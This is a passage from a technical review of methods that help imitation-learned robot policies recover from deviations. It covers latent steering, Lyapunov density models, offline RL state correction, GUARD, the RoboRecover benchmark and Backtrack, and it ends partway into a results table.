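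Neither real experiment included a policy retrained on successful rollouts. This matters most for the belt, because its 400 rollouts covered random arm poses and board positions that the demonstrations lacked. Retraining alone might therefore have produced some of the improvement.

### Which parts matter

Sun and Song's appendix replaces parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Transport | Tool Hang |
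|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 68% | 27% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 85% | 39% |
| Dynamics model trained with noisy demonstrations | 73% | 30% |
| Dynamics model trained with noisy runs of the base policy | 71% | 30% |
| Choosing among sampled actions | 80% | 32% |
| Gradient descent on the actions, without denoising | 73% | 26% |

Random noise was a poor substitute for rollouts from half-trained policies, even though it also produces deviations from the demonstrations. Half-trained policies fail in ways that resemble the final policy's failures, which may make their data more relevant.

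Sampling actions and choosing the best, much as POIR does, achieved most of the improvement on Transport but less than half of it on Tool Hang. Sun and Song suggest that the correction needed may be too rare to appear among the samples. Direct gradient descent did worst because nothing kept the actions plausible, so it could settle on actions that the dynamics model wrongly predicted would work well.

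The choice of encoder also mattered. Success on Transport was 79% with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, but 68% with an encoder trained to reconstruct images, which was no better than without steering. On Square, the reconstruction encoder led to 47% success, nine points below the base policy. An encoder trained to reconstruct whole images gives weight to details that are irrelevant to the task, so a short distance between its codes may not mean that two scenes are similar in ways that matter for the task.

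A wide range of guidance strengths worked about equally well, though results on Transport were slightly worse once $\eta$ reached 0.3. Performance was more sensitive to the threshold. A high threshold triggered too few corrections, and a low one could stop the robot from making progress. On Tool Hang, the robot sometimes got stuck while inserting the hook. Like POIR's score, $\delta$ rewards being near any demonstrated state, including the one the robot is already in.

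### What the method needs beyond demonstrations

Sun and Song describe their method as plug-and-play because it doesn't change the base policy's weights. It still needs a new dynamics model for each task. It also needs the demonstrations in order to compute their codes, so it can't be used with a policy that was published without its training data.

The rollouts are easy to collect in simulation but harder on a real robot, where somebody has to reset the scene and watch for collisions. For the cup task, the team ran the policy 80 times from deliberately unfamiliar poses. They had no intermediate checkpoints, so a person also recorded 40 sequences of free movement with a handheld gripper. The recovery from a view without the cup therefore does not show that a dynamics model can handle a kind of displacement absent from its training data. The same limit applies to Reichlin and colleagues' encoder.

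The team also chose a threshold for each simulated task by running the final policy, and set the guidance strength by trying a grid of values. The thresholds ranged from 1.1 to 5, so one task's threshold can't simply be reused on another.

### Weaker results in other laboratories

Several groups have since tested Latent Policy Barrier against their own methods, with weaker results. In *ReGuide*, Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) ran each policy 2,500 times per task. Steering changed the success rate from 56.3% to 56.1% on Square and from 46.6% to 48.4% on Transport, and left it at 3.1% on Tool Hang. This was not an exact replication, because their base policies were trained on different numbers of demonstrations than Sun and Song's, and the one for Tool Hang was far weaker despite having twice as many. But with so many runs, an improvement as large as the original would have been obvious.

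Lin and colleagues trace the weakness partly to the search for the nearest demonstrated code. Images from different stages of a task can look alike, so the target may belong to a stage the robot has already finished. They divide the demonstrations into stages and steer only towards codes from the current one. They also stop steering when the predicted code is too far from the data, because the dynamics model's gradients become unreliable there. On Transport, steering with only a lower threshold raised success by 1.4 points over no guidance, and adding the upper limit increased the gain to 4.4 points. However, the upper limit leaves the robot without guidance in the most unfamiliar states, where its base policy is also least reliable.

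In *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Latent Policy Barrier on four other simulated tasks, using the official code. Averaged over the last three checkpoints, it succeeded in 43.3% of runs and an ordinary diffusion policy in 35.1%. It did better on three tasks and worse on picking up a cube, at 46% against 52%. When each method used its best checkpoint, the ordinary policy did better overall, at 48% against 45%. Lee, Lee and colleagues kept the settings supplied with the code, whereas Sun and Song had tuned theirs for each task, which may account for part of the difference.

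Gupta and colleagues gave Latent Policy Barrier the same amount of data as their own method on tasks with a simulated robot hand, and it scored at least 20 points lower on average. All these comparisons come from researchers presenting a competing method, who had less reason to get the best results from Latent Policy Barrier. Even so, they make it doubtful that the improvements in the original paper would carry over to a new task without careful tuning.

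Any method that steers by prediction risks errors in its dynamics model, and *VLS* (2026) also adds computation at each decision. *PPGuide* (2026) avoids both problems by not using a dynamics model. It trains a classifier to estimate how much an action matters to the final outcome, and steers with the classifier's gradient.

Sun and Song acknowledge that their method corrects only short-term, local deviations from the demonstrations. On Transport it predicts 32 actions ahead, compared with POIR's five, but the same difficulty remains. If the gripper needs 60 actions to get round the cup and push it back, the cup will not have moved by the end of the prediction. The gradient will then do little to steer the robot towards the detour, and may steer it away if going round takes the gripper through unfamiliar positions.

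## Learning the long-run value of staying near the data

A dynamics model can look further ahead than Latent Policy Barrier's 32 actions, but each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so errors grow. The methods in this section instead train a network, before the robot runs, to estimate each action's long-run outcome. The robot can then compare actions without simulating the future at every decision.

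### When the quickest way back doesn't last

Suppose the cup stands a little short of its usual place, with the gripper right behind it, and the robot can push either hard or gently. After a hard push, the cup slides into its usual place, straight through it and on towards the edge of the table, too fast for the gripper to catch. An out-of-distribution score computed from single camera images might go like this, starting from 4:

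| Action | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard push | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Gentle push | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A robot that picks the action that gives the next image the lowest unfamiliarity score pushes the cup hard. A single image shows where the cup is but not how fast it is moving, so the scene looks familiar after one step even though the cup is moving too fast to stay there.

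A *value function* takes the later steps into account. Let the reward $r$ at each step be minus the score. Each successive reward is multiplied by another factor of the discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a run that ends after three steps, the hard push has a value of −(1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 9), or about −12.8, so it is now worse than the gentle push, whose value is about −5.6.

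The *Bellman equation* gives the same totals one step at a time:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') ,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next. For the hard push, the third step is worth −9, the second is worth −5 − 0.9 × 9 = −13.1, and the first is worth −1 − 0.9 × 13.1, which is −12.8 again.

The equation lets a network learn $Q$ from single recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree, so a bad ending lowers the estimated value of the earlier action that caused it. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 60 steps away counts for 55% of its full value.

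The network learns partly from its own estimates, which is a weakness. The maximum in the equation selects the action the network rates highest, even if that action is missing from the data and the network has badly overestimated its value. Most of the methods below include some protection against this error.

### Lyapunov density models

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to the density of the training data. Control theorists use a *Lyapunov function* to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. The function works like the height of a marble in a bowl. If some action can always stop the height from rising, the marble can stay in the bowl. Kang and colleagues replace the resting point with the training data.

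They start from $P(s,a)$, the density of the recorded state-action pairs. The action is included because a familiar state is of little use if everything the robot can do there is unfamiliar. Their function is

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;-\log P(s_t,a_t).$$

$-\log P$ rises as a pair becomes less familiar, so $G$ measures how unfamiliar the least familiar moment is on the best available future. If the scores in the table stand for $-\log P$ at successive moments, and no later score is higher, $G$ is 9 for the hard push and 3 for the gentle one.

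A version of the Bellman equation computes it, with a maximum in place of the sum:

$$G(s,a)=\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\;\gamma\min_{a'}G(s',a')\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, repeated updates lead to the formula above.

If $G(s,a)\le-\log c$, the robot can take action $a$ now and then choose later actions that keep the density at $c$ or above forever. This guarantee requires an exact $G$ and a deterministic world, and the robot still has to choose those later actions. An ordinary density threshold does not guarantee this, because it checks only the state-action pairs it is applied to.

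Checking the density of every step in a plan does not give the same protection, as Kang and colleagues show with an example that amounts to a corridor. Suppose the planner looks ten steps ahead, and the corridor runs ten squares in each direction from the start. In the data, people who walked left reached the end and stood still. People who walked right reached the other end and then did something different each time, but none of them turned back. The planner is rewarded for moving right, and all ten steps it checks are common in the data, so it sets off. By the time the plan includes the right-hand end, turning back is itself an unfamiliar action. If the data at that end are spread over 100 different actions, each is only a hundredth as common as a step along the corridor.

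$G$ rules out the first step to the right because every path that starts that way is unfamiliar at some point. A planner that looked eleven steps ahead would also detect the problem, but it would miss it if the corridor were one square longer.

How much freedom $G$ leaves depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that spirals outwards when left alone. If the data come from small random actions, the densest region is full of states that lead the system out of it soon afterwards, and the set in which the system can remain is tiny. The system can remain in most of the dense region if the data come from a controller that holds it steady.

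Errors weaken the guarantee quickly. Even if training is otherwise perfect, the discount factor $\gamma$ used in the analysis makes distant dangers look smaller, so the guaranteed density after $t$ steps falls from $c$ to $c$ raised to the power $\gamma^{-t}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a guarantee of 1 in 100 becomes about 1 in 290,000 after 100 steps.

Fitting errors weaken the guarantee more. Training limits only the average error over the data, and the error at a rare pair can be much larger. The bound therefore divides the average error by both $c$ and $1-\gamma$. With the same figures, and every other factor in the bound at its most favourable value, an average error of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed log-density after 100 steps by about 27. This reduces the guaranteed density by a factor of several hundred billion, which makes the guarantee useless. The real density may be far higher than this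 worst case. For some systems, including stable ones, the analysis doesn't need the discount. A robot that replans also gets a new guarantee whenever it finds another action that passes the test.

$G$ is also better at keeping a robot near the data than at bringing it back. Suppose someone knocks the arm into a state where $-\log P$ is 10 for every action. $G$ is then at least 10 for all of them, because it takes the worst value along the trajectory, including the current step. An action that returns the arm to the data and one that leaves it just as far away can both get 10. A sum of rewards, as in the cup example, would give the two actions different values.

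Kang and colleagues tested the idea on planners that use a learned dynamics model. In simulation, the planners had to move a one-legged hopping robot to a target, land a spacecraft, and control a diabetic patient's blood glucose. The researchers limited the planner with $G$, an ordinary density threshold, or the disagreement among several dynamics models, and also ran it without a limit. With the best threshold for each method, $G$ gave the highest reward on every task over five training runs, and the unlimited planner rarely succeeded.

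The threshold still mattered a good deal. The hopping robot fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to the target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one. Standing still kept it close to the data but didn't get it to the target, much as Latent Policy Barrier could get stuck while inserting a hook.

### Training the policy itself to return

Most recovery methods so far leave the base policy unchanged and add a separate component. Researchers in *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and their rewards, have instead trained the policy itself to return to states in the data. Ordinary offline methods update the policy only in recorded states, so its behaviour elsewhere is as arbitrary as a cloned policy's.

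*State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (SDC; Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) creates unfamiliar states by adding noise to recorded ones. Suppose a recording has the gripper at 30 cm and then at 29 cm. SDC might shift the starting point to 30.5 cm and train the policy to choose an action that brings the gripper near 29 cm. The policy should learn to move 1.5 cm instead of the recorded 1 cm.

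Formally, let $\hat s$ be the nudged version of a recorded state $s$. A dynamics model $M$ predicts where the policy $\pi$ will lead from $\hat s$, and a second model $N$ predicts where the recorded runs went from $s$. Training adds the objective

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s,\hat s}\;\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)),\;N(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how different two distributions are. The rest of training pursues reward as usual, so this term provides the one-step return and the value function provides the long view.

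Predicting a whole next state is hard when the state is large. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it with an *inverse dynamics model* $I(a\mid s,s')$, which takes two states and estimates the action that leads from one to the other. Their method, OSR, trains the policy to match it:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\tilde s,s'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(I(\cdot\mid\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big).$$

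Here $\tilde s$ is a recorded or nudged state, $s'$ is the recorded next state, and KL is another measure of the difference between distributions. Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the inverse model is correct and the dynamics meet some conditions, this has the same effect as directly making the next states match the data.

The inverse model's training data are less exact than the theorem, because each nudged state is still labeled with the original action. In the gripper example, the network receives 30.5 cm and 29 cm and is trained to output a 1 cm movement, which would take the gripper only to 29.5 cm. If the nudges are small compared with ordinary movements, the network can probably still infer most of the correction from the gap between the two positions.

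To test recovery, Jiang and colleagues disturbed three simulated walking and hopping robots with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions. They compared their method with SDC and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. After the longest disturbance, the scores fell by these amounts:

| Robot | CQL | SDC | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
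| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 33% | 18% | 3% |
| Walker2d (two legs, walking) | 47% | 9% | 4% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 51% | 21% | 6% |

Both correction methods clearly helped. With 5 or 10 steps of disturbance, SDC and OSR each lost less than 4% on every robot, so the evidence that OSR is better than SDC comes from the longest disturbance. The paper gives the size of the random actions as 0.001, which is tiny for robots whose motor commands range from −1 to 1. If these actions replaced the normal ones, the disturbance may have been more like briefly switching off the motors than shoving the robot.

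Returning to just any recorded state is a poor goal when many of the recordings are bad. If half the demonstrators dropped the cup, the floor is a familiar place for it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, therefore weight each recorded destination by its value. Their method, SCAS, minimises

$$\mathbb E_{s,s',\hat s}\left[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\rVert^2\right],$$

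where $V$ is the estimated value of a state and $\alpha$ is 5. A recorded step that raises the value by 0.2 gets a weight of about 2.7, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets about 0.37. The policy therefore learns mainly to return to places from which things went well. (The printed training objective rewards this error instead of penalising it, so a minus sign is evidently missing.)

Setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the preference for good states, made results markedly worse on four maze tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find a goal. The weighted term also made the policy less likely to choose actions missing from the data. Without an added CQL term, the value estimates of SDC and OSR grew without limit, but those of SCAS did not.

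In the perturbation test, Mao and colleagues added noise to the policy's actions for varying numbers of steps. SCAS scored higher than SDC, CQL and another standard method at every disturbance level tested, and its scores fell less.

A second test more closely resembles the problem of a displaced robot. Mao and colleagues took recordings of a point moving around a rectangular map, deleted every step that touched one quarter of the map, and started the agent in that quarter. SCAS left the region after 23 steps on average and scored 572. Implicit Q-learning, a common offline method without state correction, took 38 steps and scored 335. Mao and colleagues did not run SDC or OSR on this test.

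The result is a little surprising because the method's standard nudges are so small that they barely extend past the edge of the gap. Their standard deviation is 0.003, on states rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The policy therefore had no training examples in most of the gap and relied on the network to extrapolate. Larger nudges are not an easy fix, because in the four-legged robot's mazes a standard deviation of 1 made the results much worse, and 0.001 to 0.01 worked best.

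Comparisons between these methods also depend heavily on who runs them. On one set of hopper recordings, Jiang and colleagues report a score of 97 for OSR and 48 for SDC. Mao and colleagues reran both methods on the recordings of the same name and got 42 for OSR and 95 for SDC.

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guides the agent from states where the data are sparse towards states where they are dense, much as Reichlin and colleagues did with a gradient. The tests of SDC, OSR and SCAS described here were in simulation, mostly on walking robots and mazes. These methods also need recorded rewards, which most robot demonstrations lack, and they have to train the policy's weights.

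### GUARD: an anomaly score as a reward

GUARD, the system in which Gupta and colleagues compared familiarity scores, uses a learned long-run value to steer a flow policy. The policy is trained on demonstrations, and its weights then stay fixed. A separate value function learns which actions tend to lead to success and to familiar states, and its gradient adjusts the policy's actions as the policy generates them.

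The first ingredient is a reward for familiarity. If $U(s_{t+1})$ is the anomaly score of the state that follows an action (normally logpZO), the reward is

$$r^U_t=-\frac{\log U(s_{t+1})-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of $\log U$ in a first batch of runs. A typical state earns 0, and a state two standard deviations stranger than usual earns −2. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, had earlier subtracted a novelty bonus from the reward for a similar purpose, to keep a policy close to its data. Such bonuses normally encourage an agent to explore.

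GUARD adds a task reward, which in the simulated tasks is 0 in successful states and −1 everywhere else. It rescales this reward in the same way, then adds the two rewards with equal weight. The rescaling gives rare successes more influence. If the robot is in a successful state for 10% of the steps in the first batch, each of those steps gets a rescaled reward of 3 and every other step gets −0.33.

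Five networks then learn $Q$ from the combined reward. Steering towards high values tends to find the errors of a single network, so GUARD uses a pessimistic estimate,

$$L(s,a)=\text{average of the five }Q_i(s,a)-0.5\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

If all five networks give an action a value of 4, GUARD's estimate for that action is 4. If they give another action values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 5 but the estimate is about 3.6, so GUARD ranks the first action higher.

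The base policy builds each action in ten steps. Let $a_k$ be the unfinished action at a point $k$ between 0 (noise) and 1 (finished), and let $v$ be the policy's push at that point. The networks have learned only from finished actions, so GUARD first estimates where the current one will end up, $\hat a_k=a_k+(1-k)v$. It then adds the slope of the pessimistic estimate to the policy's push:

$$a_{k+\Delta}=a_k+\Delta\big[v+\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat a_k}L(s,\hat a_k)\big],$$

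where $\Delta$ is the step size. Gupta and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that, after the initial training, the added push is on average as large as the policy's own. This is strong guidance, and it acts in every state, since GUARD has no threshold that switches it on. It also doesn't need a dynamics model, because the value function already takes the consequences of each action into account.

The value function is trained in two phases because steering changes what it should predict. For the simulated tasks, Gupta and colleagues first ran the base policy for 800 episodes with some noise in its actions, and trained the networks to predict how well the base policy does after each action. A robot steered by GUARD makes different choices later on, so these values are out of date as soon as steering begins. They therefore ran the robot with steering for 150 rounds of 24 episodes and trained the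 networks on both the old and new runs. At 200 steps per episode, the two phases total 880,000 steps. Steering with values from the first phase alone worked noticeably less well.

### Results on simulated hands

The tests used four tasks for a simulated human-like hand: moving a ball, turning a pen, hammering a nail and opening a door. Gupta and colleagues measured success under ordinary conditions and with random noise added to the actions. The competing methods included Latent Policy Barrier; UA-Flow, which steers towards actions the policy is less uncertain about; and DynaGuide, which uses a dynamics model to steer towards desired outcomes.

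| Method | Ordinary conditions | Noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 60% | 41% |
| UA-Flow | 60% | 40% |
| Latent Policy Barrier | 64% | 47% |
| Value function with the task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| Greedy anomaly guidance | 72% | 52% |
| DynaGuide | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

GUARD had the highest success rate in seven of the eight combinations of task and noise. The exception was the pen task with noisy actions, where using the task reward alone succeeded slightly more often, 62% against 60%.

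GUARD is most directly comparable to the version that learned from the task reward only, since both use a value function and the same kind of steering. Adding the anomaly reward raised average success by 30 percentage points in both conditions. On the door task, GUARD succeeded 95% of the time. The version with the task reward alone did worse than no steering (21% against 37%), probably because successes were too rare for the networks to learn much from them.

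Greedy anomaly guidance steers towards state-action pairs with low anomaly scores, without accounting for what happens afterwards. Gupta and colleagues credit GUARD's 24-point lead over it to the value function. But the greedy version also had no task reward and learned only from the demonstrations, without any practice runs. Testing a value function trained on the anomaly reward alone would have separated these influences, but the paper doesn't include that test. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for GUARD as a whole than for the claim that looking ahead improves on greedy guidance.

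The policy that succeeded more often did not always stay in more familiar states. When the hand had to move the ball with noisy actions, GUARD succeeded in 79% of runs and the base policy in 45%, but GUARD's successful runs passed through less familiar states on average than the base policy's. The base policy may have succeeded only in the easier runs, which stayed near the data anyway.

The choice of anomaly score made little difference on the door task, except that using a dynamics model's prediction error led to only 61% success. That error is high whenever the physics is hard to predict, which may be the case even for an ordinary grasp. Adding this rather poor familiarity signal still worked much better than using the task reward alone, which achieved 21% success.

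Gupta and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and the reversal between OSR and SDC is a reason to treat the size of the gaps with caution. Latent Policy Barrier and greedy guidance also work without a task reward, so GUARD had information they lacked. The action noise pushed the hand off course gradually, and no test began with the hand or the object far outside the demonstrations, so the results are better evidence about avoiding drift than about returning from a large displacement.

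### A real hand and a screwdriver

Gupta and colleagues also tried GUARD on a real robot hand with 16 joints, which had to handle a screwdriver using only its fingers. In one task it had to keep rotating the screwdriver without dropping it. In the other two, it had to turn a horizontal screwdriver upright and hold it for at least five seconds, with the palm facing down in one task and up in the other. All the training, including the practice runs, took place in simulation. Each method had 20 trials per task.

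| Task | Success, base policy | Success, GUARD | Drops, base policy | Drops, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous rotation | 20% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Reorientation, palm down | 70% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Reorientation, palm up | 30% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for rotation about 2% of the time, and a gap as large as the one for the palm-down task about 9% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. In one rotation run, the fingers lost their hold twice, and each time GUARD made a larger correction and restored the grasp. This is small-scale recovery in a task where simply moving back along a density gradient would make little sense, because the fingers have to keep changing their contact with the object.

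Results on the palm-up task were worse with GUARD. Successes fell from six trials to two, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time, but drops also rose from one to four. The real screwdriver often rotated partway through the movement, which rarely happened under the same policy in simulation. The team attributes this difference to inaccurate contact modelling in the simulator. Because the value function was trained on very few examples of this rotation, the team suspects that it could neither predict the problem nor provide the right correction. GUARD still adjusted every action, whether or not the value estimates were accurate. Disagreement among the five networks should lower the estimate for unfamiliar actions, but networks trained on the same flawed simulation can all produce similar wrong values.

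The team plans to vary the simulated physics more widely and to include real runs in the training. For each screwdriver task, GUARD learned from 2,000 runs of the base policy and about 5,000 steered ones. If each lasted 40 seconds, as the demonstrations did, collecting that many on the real hand would take about 79 hours, not counting the time someone would spend picking up the screwdriver.

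## Retracing steps, and how well large robot policies recover

The recovery methods described so far supplement policies that mostly learned a single task, often from a few hundred demonstrations or fewer. Vision-language-action models learn many tasks, sometimes from several kinds of robot. A model trained this broadly might correct its own missed grasps, making a separate recovery method unnecessary.

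Tests suggest that this hasn't happened yet. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started large policies partway through simulated tasks that had already gone wrong. Most finished the task far less often than from an ordinary start.

### Starting in the middle of a mistake

RoboRecover contains 2,000 scenarios. Half use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks with written instructions, and half use RoboTwin, which has two-arm tasks. In each half, 800 scenarios are for developing recovery methods and 200 are for testing.

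Each scenario stores the actions that led to the mistake. A program recreates the mistake by resetting the simulator to the start of the original run and replaying those actions. For example, if the gripper knocked a cup aside at step 80, the replay knocks it aside again, and the policy under test might take over at step 95. The policy gets the original instruction and the full number of steps allowed for the task. Every policy therefore faces the same situation, which would be hard to arrange with real objects. Replays can differ slightly from the original run, so Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if the gripper and the objects ended up within 2 mm of their original positions and the images nearly matched.

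Three people reviewed each run and marked the point where a lasting deviation had set in. They also labelled the stage that the robot had to resume (approach, contact, move or place) and the type of deviation:

- *Wrong target*: the robot is dealing with the wrong object or goal area.
- *Wrong pose*: the robot is badly positioned relative to the object.
- *Stage rollback*: the robot has lost a grasp or other progress.
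- *Scene change*: earlier actions have altered the scene so much that the original plan no longer works.

If the robot drops the cup on the way to the bin and has to reach for it again, the stage is approach and the type is stage rollback. Success can depend heavily on the stage. LingBot-VA, the best policy on RoboTwin, recovered from 86% of wrong poses during the approach but only 22% during placing.

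The results on LIBERO were:

| Policy | Success from normal starts | Success from all deviations | Success from natural deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 85.17% | 37.80% | 48.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.17% | 64.40% | 58.1% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% | 55.7% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% | 59.5% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% | 70.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% | 67.1% |

UnifoLM was the best policy from normal starts, failing about once in 85 runs, but it failed in more than half of runs that began with a deviation. $\pi_{0.5}$ ranked fourth from normal starts and first from deviations. On RoboTwin, deviations reduced LingBot-VA's success rate from 83.75% to 59.50%, but reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s only from 34.50% to 32.60%, since it already failed most tasks without them.

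The size of these drops depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. Four policies each attempted every candidate scenario five times, and the team kept only those where 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This removed slips that almost any policy corrects, so the table may understate how often these policies recover in ordinary use. It also removed situations that almost no policy recovers from, and the team had already excluded irreversible damage, such as a broken cup. For comparison, a person operating the simulated robot recovered from 82% of the 50 LIBERO deviations they tried.

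The last column of the table covers only the 42 scenarios in which a policy failed without interference. Strong policies seldom fail on LIBERO, so the team created another 127 scenarios by adding random noise to a policy's actions during the first 150 steps. In the other 31, a person steered the robot into trouble. On the 42 natural failures, Cosmos-Policy and Fast-WAM, which both draw on models that learn from video, did best, and $\pi_{0.5}$ did slightly worse than UnifoLM. But 12 of the 42 came from $\pi_{0.5}$'s own failures and only 5 from UnifoLM's, which puts $\pi_{0.5}$ at a disadvantage.

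### Mistakes that another policy can correct

A policy does especially badly with its own mistakes. All 200 RoboTwin test scenarios come from natural failures, and Li and colleagues recorded which policy caused each one. They then let all six policies try to recover:

| Policy that caused the deviations | Its own recovery rate | Average of the other five | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
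| X-VLA | 18% | 49% | 58% |
| LingBot-VLA | 20% | 56% | 70% |
| SmolVLA | 17% | 51% | 61% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 15% | 45% | 67% |

The scenarios come from failed runs, and the reviewers discarded any deviation that the policy went on to correct by itself, so the 15% to 20% figures don't measure how often a policy corrects its mistakes overall. The difficulty filter also favours the other policies. If the policy that caused a deviation failed all five of its screening attempts, the scenario stayed in the benchmark only if the other three screening policies succeeded at least twice between them. The last column is also biased upward, because it shows the best of five policies, chosen after the results were known.

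Even on average, the other five policies recover at nearly three times the original policy's rate. Bad luck can't explain much of this gap, because a policy that had failed by chance would do better when it tried again. More likely, each policy has persistent weaknesses that differ from those of the others. On LIBERO, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ also recovered from only about 30% of their own deviations, while the best alternatives recovered from 70% and 92%, though these groups have just 16 and 12 scenarios.

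There is less evidence from physical robots. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran four policies on a low-cost arm, with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They counted a recovery when the robot restored a valid state and resumed progress, even if it never finished the task. The policies varied substantially in their ability to recover. The main cause of failure was unsteady execution, such as a slipping grasp or a movement repeated without progress.

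### Going back along the robot's own path

One way to help a policy with a blind spot is to move the robot back to where it was before the trouble started. The robot has a record of where its arm has been, so it can choose an earlier position as the target without a density model of the demonstrations, and return there without a dynamics model. The path back is also likely to be clear because the arm has just moved along it, whereas a density gradient may point through an obstacle.

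Retracing steps works only if the policy can handle the earlier state. That is a reasonable assumption if the run began normally and then went wrong. If the cup was in an unfamiliar corner from the start, every earlier state has the same problem, and the robot would have to move the cup, as it does in Gao and colleagues' method.

Retracing steps to recover from errors predates learned policies. *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks* (2014) proposed that an assembly robot should run its program backwards after an error and then try again. The second attempt would hopefully avoid many errors, because positions and sensor readings vary slightly between attempts. Most commercial controllers could already step backwards through a program, but this was mainly for debugging, and an operator had to judge whether each step was reversible.

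Li and colleagues tested a simulated form of this, called *reversion*, with $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO. The policy starts 30 steps before the marked deviation, when less has gone wrong. They also tested *correction*, in which a second controller takes over at the deviation for 30 steps and then returns control to $\pi_{0.5}$. They trained this controller on other policies' successful recoveries, from training scenarios where $\pi_{0.5}$ recovered less than 40% of the time and at least one other policy recovered more than 60% of the time.

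| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | 64.4% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Reversion when a monitor triggers it | 77.0% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Correction when a monitor triggers it | 75.5% |

Reversion looks better than correction, but it solves an easier problem. The paper describes it as restarting the simulation from an earlier point and doesn't mention the arm moving back. The objects presumably return to their earlier positions too, which a real robot can't achieve by moving its arm back. Correction starts from the current state, so a physical robot could use it directly.

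The monitor is a vision-language model that classifies each camera image as before or after the deviation. During training, every image from the deviation onwards counted as "after", even in runs that later succeeded. Every test run also starts at the deviation, so a perfect monitor would trigger immediately and give the same result as reversion without a monitor. Its advantage must therefore come from chance or from runs where it triggers late or not at all, which let $\pi_{0.5}$ attempt recovery without reverting first. On RoboTwin, with X-VLA as the base policy, the monitor never triggered in 24% of runs. Recovery rose from 49.8% to 54.5% with reversion alone and to 59.0% with reversion and the monitor.

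### Backtrack, from trigger to retry

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, make the simulated arm return to an earlier position. Their method, Backtrack, leaves the policy's weights unchanged and adds a network that estimates the probability that the current run will fail. This network, which adds less than 1% to the policy's size, uses numbers the policy has already computed while choosing its actions.

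The network learns from complete runs of the policy, each labelled only as a success or a failure. Every image from a failed run gets the label "failure", including those from before anything went wrong. The network therefore predicts failure rather than measuring familiarity, and unlike the detectors of Xu and colleagues, it needs examples of failure for training. Collecting these takes many runs when the policy rarely fails. For $\pi_{0.5}$, 14,000 simulated runs contained only 676 failures.

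Suppose the gripper closes beside the cup and moves toward the bin without it. The network updates its estimate each time the policy is due to produce a new batch of actions. For SmolVLA, Backtrack pauses the policy once the estimate exceeds 0.97. The arm then retraces its path for at least 50 steps and continues until the estimate falls below 0.2 or the arm has gone back 150 steps. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the threshold is 0.99 and the arm always goes back 50 steps. For $\pi_0$-FAST, a version of $\pi_0$ that generates actions as a sequence of discrete symbols, the threshold is 0.90 and the arm goes back 25 to 100 steps.

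The arm reverses its actual movements, which may differ from the policy's commands. If the policy commands a 2 cm downward move but the table stops the gripper after 0.5 cm, reversing the command would lift the gripper 1.5 cm too high. Backtrack also replays the gripper's commands in reverse order, so going back past the failed grasp opens the gripper.

The same policy then observes the scene and tries again. Backtrack can't trigger for the next 50 steps, so it doesn't react immediately to the state it has just left, and it can intervene at most three times in a run. A deterministic policy that returned to exactly the same state would repeat its mistake. A retry can go differently because the arm returns only approximately, the scene may have changed, and the policy may sample different actions. Landeg and Tambe didn't test which of these matters most.

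They evaluated Backtrack mainly on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten tasks with several steps each, using 2,500 runs per condition:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with Backtrack | Gain in percentage points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
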